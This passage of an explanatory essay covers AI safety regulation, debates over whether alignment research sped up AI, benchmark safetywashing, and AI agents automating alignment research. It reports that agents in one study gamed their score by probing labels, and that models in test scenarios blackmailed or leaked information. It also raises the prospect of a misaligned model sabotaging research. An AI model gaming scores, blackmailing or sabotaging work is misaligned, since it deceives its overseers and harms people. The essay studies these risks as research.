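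California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this a legal duty. Its main requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Companies choose their own tests, thresholds and safeguards, and they can change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore make a company explain a decision like Anthropic's but wouldn't prevent it.

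The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Thirteen independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, so a few people influenced rules for a whole industry. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models have to assess risks that include loss of control, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and use tests that are at least state of the art. They also have to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

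According to Reuters, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Voluntary |
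| Main demand | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce risks, with outside evaluation | Safety teams and outside auditors |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, under the AI Act | None |
| Required alignment technique | None | None, but it gives examples of safeguards | None so far |

The California fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, so the damage to the company's reputation probably matters more than the money.

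The EU code comes closest to favouring particular techniques. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training models to refuse some requests and using new methods to make their written reasoning transparent, though companies may choose others. The code also calls for state-of-the-art tests, so researchers who develop a better test can raise its standard without anyone having to amend it.

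One good reason not to write techniques into rules is that expert advice can change within a few years. Shah recalls that two or three years before the interview, people liked the idea of adding alignment research to a model's early training data so that the model could later help with such research. Many now want to filter out that material, because it describes malicious AI systems and explains the safeguards that a misaligned model would have to evade. A rule based on the earlier view would have required developers to include material that safety researchers now advise against using.

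Rules about process can still affect which technique a company chooses. Suppose a household-robot company has to show an auditor that its robot isn't hiding dust. This costs $1 million if the robot writes out readable reasoning, but $5 million if it reasons in internal numbers, because the company then has to run far more physical tests. If the unreadable design saves $3 million in computing, the company would have chosen it before the rule, but now that design leaves it $1 million worse off. The rule has this effect only if the auditor insists on good evidence. If the auditor accepts a short written assurance for either design, the company will still choose the unreadable one.

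## Does safety research speed up the AI it is meant to make safe?

If alignment researchers can influence which techniques companies adopt, they can also do harm. Many have judged their work by whether it contributes to differential progress, which means advancing safety-relevant techniques faster than dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By this standard, a researcher may speed AI up a little in exchange for a larger gain in safety. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that this exchange went badly, with alignment researchers using their great influence over the past decade largely to make AI more capable.

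### From alignment theory to larger models

Ngo argues that it is hard to know what a piece of research has changed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it and there are many possible futures to consider. A researcher who wants to join an exciting project at a prestigious company can usually think of a future in which the project helps. Ngo believes alignment researchers often deceived themselves this way.

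Researchers can more easily deceive themselves about the safety benefits of their work as it moves further from the original problem. Christiano developed RLHF as a step toward amplification, which was a direct attempt at a hard part of alignment. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led OpenAI's push for larger language models, partly on the grounds that research like Christiano's needed stronger ones. If each of these two steps has a 50% chance of succeeding, the larger models have a 25% chance of helping with the original problem, but they make AI more capable whether or not they help.

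Ngo finds similar reasoning in Anthropic's first paper, which presented a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". In his view, the company was inventing an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer.

Few people in the field challenged these arguments publicly. Ngo blames a fear of criticizing powerful people and a habit of assuming good intentions. He includes himself in this criticism, since he once downvoted a post on the subject, probably because he feared it would alienate OpenAI.

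He concludes that nobody should entrust great power to people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals, or to a community that doesn't hold them accountable. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

Ngo's history is better evidence of what researchers did than of why they did it. He criticized Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper showing that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power. Ngo withdrew the criticism after readers pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Another reader noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, had praised an early study that used human feedback to train a model to summarize text. Ngo replied that this made him somewhat more inclined to see the work as "a reasonable bet at the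 time".

### Does early progress prevent a sudden jump?

Some alignment researchers defended faster progress as a safety measure because it could reduce an overhang, which exists when developers could make AI much more capable with resources that are already available but haven't yet done so. If developers notice this late, they may use those resources all at once, and AI may improve too abruptly for anyone to respond. Using the resources up early would make later progress slower. Christiano, for example, thought it would be significantly better if training the first transformative AI system cost $10 billion than if it cost $1 billion, because lower initial spending leaves more room for a sudden increase.

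Suppose AI becomes dangerous gradually while the computing power behind the leading model grows 100-fold, and the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. Companies that already use all the chips they can get take five years to cross this range. Companies that have been using only a tenth of the supply enter the range 2.5 years later, then catch up by using the rest. Both leave the range on the same date, so early spending gives researchers five years instead of 2.5 to study nearly dangerous systems.

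But early success may attract money for more chip factories. The last two rows of the table assume that supply grows 4-fold a year once AI enters the dangerous range.

| | Enters the range | Leaves the range | Years inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady chip supply, early spending | Year 0 | Year 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Steady chip supply, late spending | Year 2.5 | Year 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Chip boom, early spending | Year 0 | Year 3.3 | 3.3 |
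| Chip boom, late spending | Year 2.5 | Year 4.2 | 1.7 |

If there is a boom, early spending still gives researchers about 20 more months with nearly dangerous systems, but the most dangerous systems arrive 10 months sooner. Whether this is better overall depends on how much alignment research needs access to nearly dangerous systems and how much it needs time.

Ngo argues that the boom has happened. He cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He also recalls Sam Altman telling people at OpenAI that faster progress would reduce the overhang in computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the overhang.

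His other objection is that people can use the overhang argument to justify speeding up anything. One researcher can justify working on better algorithms because chips will limit progress anyway, and another can justify helping AI researchers get American visas because something else will limit it. If everyone removes one limit and relies on the others, no limits remain. Many safety researchers also now expect that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips, so a chip shortage might offer little protection.

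One reader thought Ngo had misunderstood the defence, which concerns the speed of progress at a given level of capability, not on a given date. Even a software-driven takeoff would be slower with fewer chips. Another reader answered that AI now seems likely to reach that stage just as chip investment is growing fastest, so the effort to use up the overhang came at nearly the worst possible time. Sam Marks of Anthropic defends much of the work that Ngo criticizes, but he calls the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". The arguments were coherent, but they assumed that the supply of chips wouldn't grow much in response to AI's success, and it did.

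### No credit for restraint

Jan Kulveit belongs to ACS, the group that kept quiet in 2023 about ways to make language models more capable. In the discussion under *What just happened?*, he says people get almost no credit for steps they didn't take. He thinks if ACS had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money until its funding improved in 2026.

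Kulveit also questions one of Ngo's examples of integrity, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned about the risks of its work. People listened partly because he had worked there. Someone with more foresight might never have joined, and would then have had trouble getting noticed.

Ngo replied that communities which learn to reward restraint will be more effective in the long run, even if they stay smaller. He acknowledged that working at OpenAI has given him money and prestige, which should make people more sceptical of his advice.

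Rewarding restraint is hard because anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept it secret. One commenter suggested publishing a hash of the idea, a short code that is computed from a text but doesn't reveal it. If someone else later published the same idea, the first person could release the original text and show that it matched the code. Another commenter had considered this but found that proving an idea was any good would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A third thought that having an idea is only a small part of making it work.

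### How much good did the work do?

Marks gave the most detailed reply from someone doing the kind of work Ngo criticizes. He accepts that alignment research has made AI more valuable to companies, and thinks this was more or less inevitable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. A chatbot that ignores instructions is harder to sell, so fixing it helps both safety and sales. Marks therefore wants the benefits weighed against the acceleration, and thinks Ngo assumes the benefits were close to zero.

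He also defends studying RLHF before debate, because without results from the simpler method, researchers wouldn't know whether debate had helped or whether human judgements alone would have done as well. This is a good reason to test RLHF, but a small experiment could have provided the comparison without a product used by millions of people.

Christiano's earlier defence of RLHF, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, says it is very unclear whether the method's fundamental difficulties become fatal before or after AI is powerful enough to transform society, including alignment research itself. If they become fatal only afterwards, an imperfect method could still get developers to the point where they have much better help with alignment.

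Researchers inside companies may also have changed attitudes. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalled that the company used to coach researchers to dismiss questions about human extinction as alarmism drawn from science fiction. Researchers could acknowledge the risk more openly only after months of internal advocacy. The arrival of people such as Irving and Shah helped. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a benefit that a count of technical contributions would leave out.

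According to another reply, alignment researchers probably lacked the power to act very differently. It lists the main disputes over OpenAI's direction, from Elon Musk's departure to the company's attempt to become fully for-profit, and says safety-minded people won only the first and the last. They won the last with help from former employees, Nobel laureates and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The reply adds that the field had little to persuade sceptics with, because it argued mostly from theory until capable models provided experimental evidence.

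But researchers can lose disputes with company leaders and still have a large influence on technology. They didn't have to win a dispute to develop RLHF, because their employers wanted it. They may have had more power the better their work suited the companies, which would explain how both Ngo and his critics could be right.

A harder disagreement is over how to judge the people involved. One reader objected that researchers had accepted some acceleration in return for other benefits, so Ngo can't show that they failed by their own standards without estimating both the acceleration and the benefits. Ngo answered that such estimates depend on events nobody can observe. He wants people to treat such arguments as rationalization unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by publicly criticizing an employer. The reader thought this would rule out too many good plans.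 Ngo's rule would prevent some self-deception, but people can't use it to tell whether a project is harmful, since honest people can also misjudge their effects.

### Safety as a share of all AI work

An alignment researcher has proposed a simple way to compare the good and harm of a project. Let s be all the safety work in the world and c all the capabilities work. The outcome is good if

s > c / k

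where k is a constant that nobody knows. Dividing both sides by c gives s/c > 1/k, so anything that raises the ratio of safety to capabilities improves the odds.

Suppose the world has done 3 units of safety work and 97 of capabilities work, and a project adds half a unit to each. The ratio rises from 3/97, or 0.031, to 3.5/97.5, or 0.036. If k is 30, a good outcome requires a ratio above 0.033, so the project turns a bad outcome into a good one, even though half of its work went into capabilities.

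The standard is very lenient, because any project passes if its share of safety work is above the world's 3%. A project that adds 0.1 units of safety and 1.9 of capabilities raises the ratio slightly, although 95% of what it adds is capabilities. One reader objected that this makes a project look good merely because it is less harmful than average. If most factories on a river dump a tonne of poison a day, a new one that dumps half a tonne lowers the average but still adds poison to the river.

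Another reader proposed comparing a project with the world's total effort over time, not just with today's. If people become much more worried as AI gets more powerful, the final totals might be 20 units of safety to 80 of capabilities. The project that was 95% capabilities would then lower the ratio of safety to capabilities. The reader also thought that futures where the outcome is close should count for more, because those are the ones where a project could make a difference.

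In the model, the lost time matters little. Suppose the world does 97 units of capabilities work and 3 units of safety work a year, and a project adds half a unit of each. The extra capabilities work brings dangerous AI forward by about two days, in which others would have done about 0.015 units of safety work. The project's safety work is more than thirty times that amount, so the project looks well worth doing as long as one unit of safety work can replace any other.

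### Work that can't be hurried

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its work on alignment theory, rejects that assumption in *a note about differential technological development*. Many people can test a model's behaviour at the same time, but it may not be possible to develop a new theory until an earlier one exists, or even until a generation of researchers has grown up with the earlier theory and can see its flaws.

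Soares imagines that aligning very advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years leaves 24, too few to finish the 25-year pieces. This would be fatal even if the project completed the other 900 person-years.

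People often justify capabilities work by saying that alignment research will go faster once there is a powerful AI system to study. Soares expects many more researchers to join at that point, but with very little time left. He still accepts some alignment research that might speed up AI, and is more willing to take that risk for theoretical work because it contributes to the part of alignment that takes longest.

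The argument is easier to apply to a whole field than to one researcher. In Soares's example, a project that brings dangerous AI forward by four days, roughly what Christiano guessed for his own early work, uses up only about 1% of the one-year margin. Together, 92 such projects would use up all of it.

Critics mostly questioned whether alignment needs such long sequences of work. One argued that developers might manage with a "craft" of alignment, meaning methods that work well enough on the next generation of models without a complete theory. They could then use those models to help align later ones. Another pointed out that engineers have worked much faster in wartime by working in parallel. The reply was that engineers can work in parallel once they know what they are trying to build, which alignment researchers don't yet know.

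Soares's example also assumes that the project brings dangerous AI closer. If AI progress also depends on a sequence of discoveries, work outside that sequence may not speed it up. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how limits of this kind could slow AI research even after AI systems take it over. A safety project brings dangerous AI forward the most if it removes the obstacle that was delaying everything else, as Ngo believes language models did.

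### What a result unlocks

The researcher who estimated an effective crowd of about 10 in robustness examines those obstacles by picturing research as a technology tree, like the ones in strategy games, where each discovery makes others easier to reach. Some branches lead to beneficial superintelligent AI and others to harmful superintelligent AI. The hastiest developers will start building either kind as soon as it is possible, so the aim is to reach a beneficial version first. A powerful group can work directly toward one, but a weak group does better to predict which methods the rest of the field will be using and find ways to make those safer.

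Two results can have the same ratio of safety to capabilities but lead to very different later advances. Suppose two alignment projects each make household robots 5% more useful. One teaches them to recognize fragile objects, which leads to little beyond less breakage. The other teaches them to follow a plan for weeks without supervision, which might help a robot remember its owner's wishes but would also help an AI system run a cyberattack. The researcher worries much more about abilities that nobody had before than about small improvements to existing products.

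A better method for making AI do what people want is probably less risky than a partial result such as robustness, because companies will mostly use the method for that purpose.

But the tree is useful only if people can predict what a discovery will lead to. Readers disagreed about whether 2023 computers could run a dangerous AI system if someone found the right algorithm, so they couldn't have agreed on which discoveries to avoid. One reader also warned that keeping dangerous ideas secret can leave safety researchers unprepared. Autonomous agents surprised some people working on alignment, though others had expected them.

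### Do safety scores measure safety?

All these methods require people to tell safety from capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how well existing benchmarks do this. They scored 26 chat models on general capability, using twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test results that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, so the models differed mostly in how good they were at nearly everything.

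They then compared each model's rank for capability with its rank on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for safety, the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

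In Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades. These supposed measures of alignment were about as closely correlated with capability as ordinary capability tests were with each other (0.68 on average). A co-author of the paper later wrote, in reply to Ngo, that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with capability.

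Ren and colleagues use the word "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as progress on safety. A company could train a larger model, do no safety work and still announce better alignment scores. But the study doesn't show that safety methods cause capability gains. Companies may give their best models the most safety training, which would produce the same correlation. Since people usually prefer answers from more capable models, the results for these two benchmarks may not apply to tests for deception or sabotage.

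*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) later used the study's data and code to choose benchmarks that measure something distinct from capability, including tests of flattery and of resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards.

Later work also shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the official score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records correctly identified as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when only nine models had been tested, so small samples can be very misleading. A program that called every record unsafe would have had a higher official score than five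 of the models.

Greater capability can also go with worse behaviour. In fictional scenarios that let models blackmail someone or leak information, Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). A benchmark on which more capable models score no better, or even worse, is therefore not necessarily a good measure of safety in general. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models similarly, while tests that shared a label such as refusal, bias or unsafe content detection often ranked them differently. Safety may have more separate parts than capability does, in which case no single score can show whether a project has improved it.

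### Influence or absorption?

The larger field absorbs alignment research when companies take the parts that improve their products and drop the rest. This can look like success, because companies adopt the methods and hire the researchers. One way to tell absorption from success is to compare the safety of equally capable models. Suppose household robots have gained 2 points on a safety test for every 10% increase in the number of chores they can do. If a new robot does 20% more chores and scores 7 points higher, the trend accounts for 4 points and a new safety method might account for the other 3. The comparison is imperfect, because earlier safety work may have contributed to the trend.

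Marks says that alignment work on commercial models often replaces work that people with no particular interest in safety would otherwise do. If a safety researcher leaves such a project and the company quickly assigns another engineer to it, the researcher was probably adding labour to work the company already wanted done. The evidence that the researcher influenced the company is stronger if the work would have stopped without them, or if it led the company to give something up.

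It would also help if researchers said in advance what would change their minds. A team that builds a more capable model to study debate could set a date by which it expects useful results, and stop if it has none by then. Ngo recommends stating the beliefs behind such decisions publicly and admitting when they prove wrong. He argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outside researchers could have responded when the company began advancing them.

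Marks's own test is whether he would be glad for every AI developer to have his results. OpenAI's study of penalties on written reasoning would probably pass, because it helps any developer avoid a mistake and does little to make models more capable. Marks publishes less than he used to. He says some of his recent work is too routine to write up, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some makes those models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to stay ahead of competitors. One of his favourite proposals is to require AI companies to devote substantial computing power to research they make public.

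## Does the number of researchers matter once AI does the research?

A company that can run thousands of copies of a capable model can get more research done without hiring anyone, but it needs chips to run the models and their experiments. How much each team can do then depends on its people, its share of the chips, and whether it can use the best model.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 30 of them in safety, and its AI systems do as much research as another 10,000 people. The table lists human and AI labour in the same units.

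| | Safety | Capabilities | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 30 | 970 | 3% |
| Safety gets 3% of AI labour | 330 | 10,670 | 3% |
| Safety gets 20% of AI labour | 2,030 | 8,970 | 18% |

Raising safety research's share of AI labour from 3% to 20% would make the safety effort about six times as large and reduce the labour for capabilities research by only 16%. Hiring 30 more safety researchers would hardly change the ratio of safety to capabilities research.

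Labour isn't enough if experiments also need chips. A simple model of this is

output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so that doubling both doubles the output. If safety gets 20% of the AI labour but its experiments still get only 3% of the chips, its output rises about 2.5-fold instead of sixfold.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is doubtful. But other measurements also show fast progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64%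 in April 2026.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it on one chip and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The model has 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, with at least two on each of the eight tasks. The best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

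Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, so a result that took an expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The best models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have doubled steadily, about every 15 months, so the recent models mainly reach good results sooner.

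For a safety team, using a model like this is similar to having more than twice as much time on its chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and they told the models which problem to solve. Much of alignment research doesn't meet these conditions.

### AI systems doing alignment research

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem from alignment itself. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. To imitate this, the researchers had a small model label examples for a larger one, and asked how much of the larger model's ability this imperfect teaching could bring out. They measured

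share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

where the best score is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for judging which of two chat answers is better, and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents did better when each started in a different direction. When they chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few ideas, so 1,000 copies of one model may be worth much less than 1,000 independent researchers.

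The comparison favoured the agents, which could invent new methods while the people tuned old ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks. When the researchers tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, it added half a point, which could have been chance.

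A second experiment, from August, was closer to the work companies need done. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to work on, including flattery, deception and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and saw its scores on several public tests. The overall score multiplied the improvements, so a method that improved results on two tests but not on a third scored zero.

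For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for further testing worked on larger models too. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

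The methods may have made the small models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this skill fell for all ten faults, and by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted the methods because the samples were too small to rule out chance. A company that sells an assistant would want a larger test before using these methods.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, against 72% for the model Anthropic released. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 examples. This is the best sign so far that AI labour could replace some of a company's own alignment work, although they didn't check whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

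### Who can tell whether the research is good?

Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that having a score makes an enormous difference to what AI can safely take over. Some alignment research has a number to raise or lower, such as how often a model flatters its user. Much of the rest has no single number but resembles ordinary science, where experiments eventually expose bad ideas and scientists have a good record of recognizing progress.

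Conceptual research is harder because people can only think and argue about it, and they often fail to agree. Examples include deciding which dangers to expect from systems that don't exist yet and the early work on debate and amplification. An AI system's answer is also harder to trust than a colleague's, since a colleague is usually trying to get it right. A model may have learned to write whatever its judges find convincing, and one that was working against its developers could include mistakes on purpose.

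*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of research judgement, gives some support to this concern. Safety researchers compared proposals for experiments, and the test used 92 pairs where the preference was strong. Scores from other researchers matched these preferences about 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5, and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. People found the task difficult too, and their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed their disagreements.

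If people still have to judge the results, they limit how fast research can go. Let h be the share of the work that people must do, and k the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

Suppose AI does its share of the work 10 times as fast as people would, and people still have to do 10% of the work in capabilities research but 50% in alignment. Capabilities research becomes 5.3 times as fast and alignment research 1.8 times. More AI labour alone could never make alignment research more than twice as fast. Doubling the number of people who judge the results would raise its speed-up from 1.8 to 3.3, if they can divide the judging among them. So the number of alignment researchers still matters a great deal for work that only people can check, but much less for work that can be scored with a test.

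### Which field speeds up first?

One forecaster expects most areas of capabilities research to speed up tenfold before safety research does. The forecaster scored five areas of each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning AI can speed up the work more easily. Averaging the areas gives these results.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
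| Held back by labour more than by chips | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk that AI sabotages it | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

The first row accounts for almost all of the gap. Without it, the averages would be 5.9 and 6.0. The second row favours safety, because many safety experiments need little compute and extra labour is useful even without more chips. The two fields would be level if the second row's weight rose from 2.5 to about 5.4. The scores are one person's judgements after about a week's thought, averaged with ratings from AI models, so they are more useful for understanding the reasoning than for predicting the outcome.

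Scores also vary within each field. Better algorithms for the first stage of training score below three of the five safety areas because testing them takes so many chips. Alignment theory ranks last of the ten areas.

A reader of the forecast thought it underestimated a problem for capabilities research. Once models can do week-long tasks, developers need much longer to measure whether a new model is better. Chen and colleagues see the same problem in alignment, because some faults may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. They worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capability.

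Carlsmith is more hopeful. Companies can't sell AI systems for science or business strategy without learning to evaluate the systems' work in those areas, so he expects them to work hard on this. AI could also do the experimental part of alignment research first, including experiments on how to check conceptual work. His main goal is a system that matches the best human alignment researchers. He thinks people can probably build one without major conceptual advances, and that it could then help with the harder questions.

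Others who expect automation to help say that safety may not even need a larger share of the labour. If AI makes both fields ten times as fast, a company that keeps giving safety 5% gets ten times as much safety research as well. This preserves the present balance between them, which helps only if that balance is good enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that it is. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. Anthropic also isn't confident that anyone could solve alignment in a future where only computing power limits the pace of AI progress. The Decoder quotes it as calling this "something we are least certain about."

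### What companies have promised

Critics of these plans expect companies to divide AI labour between capabilities and alignment as they now divide staff. Companies already employ plenty of people who could do alignment research, but assign most of their researchers to capabilities. They may say that they will shift towards alignment once their models become dangerous, but a competitor will probably still be a few months behind, so they will have the same reason as now to favour capabilities.

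OpenAI's record supports the critics. In 2023 the company promised its Superalignment team 20% of its existing computing power, but the team reportedly never received that much. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people who knew the team's work spoke to a reporter.

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow capabilities research so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reported that the company was moving technical staff to safeguards work during the delay. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research.

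Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the wait hopelessly inadequate, like slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h near a cliff in thick fog. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days, because a company can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

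The wait could help safety research more than it slows capabilities research, but that depends on how Anthropic uses its chips during the 14 days. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days and normally gives safety 3% of its AI labour. If it gave safety all of that labour during each wait, safety's average share would rise to 18%, close to the 20% in the first example. If capabilities researchers kept running the old model on the same chips, the share would stay at 3%, and safety researchers would gain only from having the better model two weeks early. If that model made them 20% faster, they would get about three extra days of work from each wait.

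Anthropic hasn't promised safety any particular share of its AI labour, during the wait or afterwards. The promise is also too new to know whether the company will keep it. But Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who are meant to have access like an employee's. If that access covers how the company uses its models and chips, they could check whether it keeps the promise, which nobody outside OpenAI could do in 2023.
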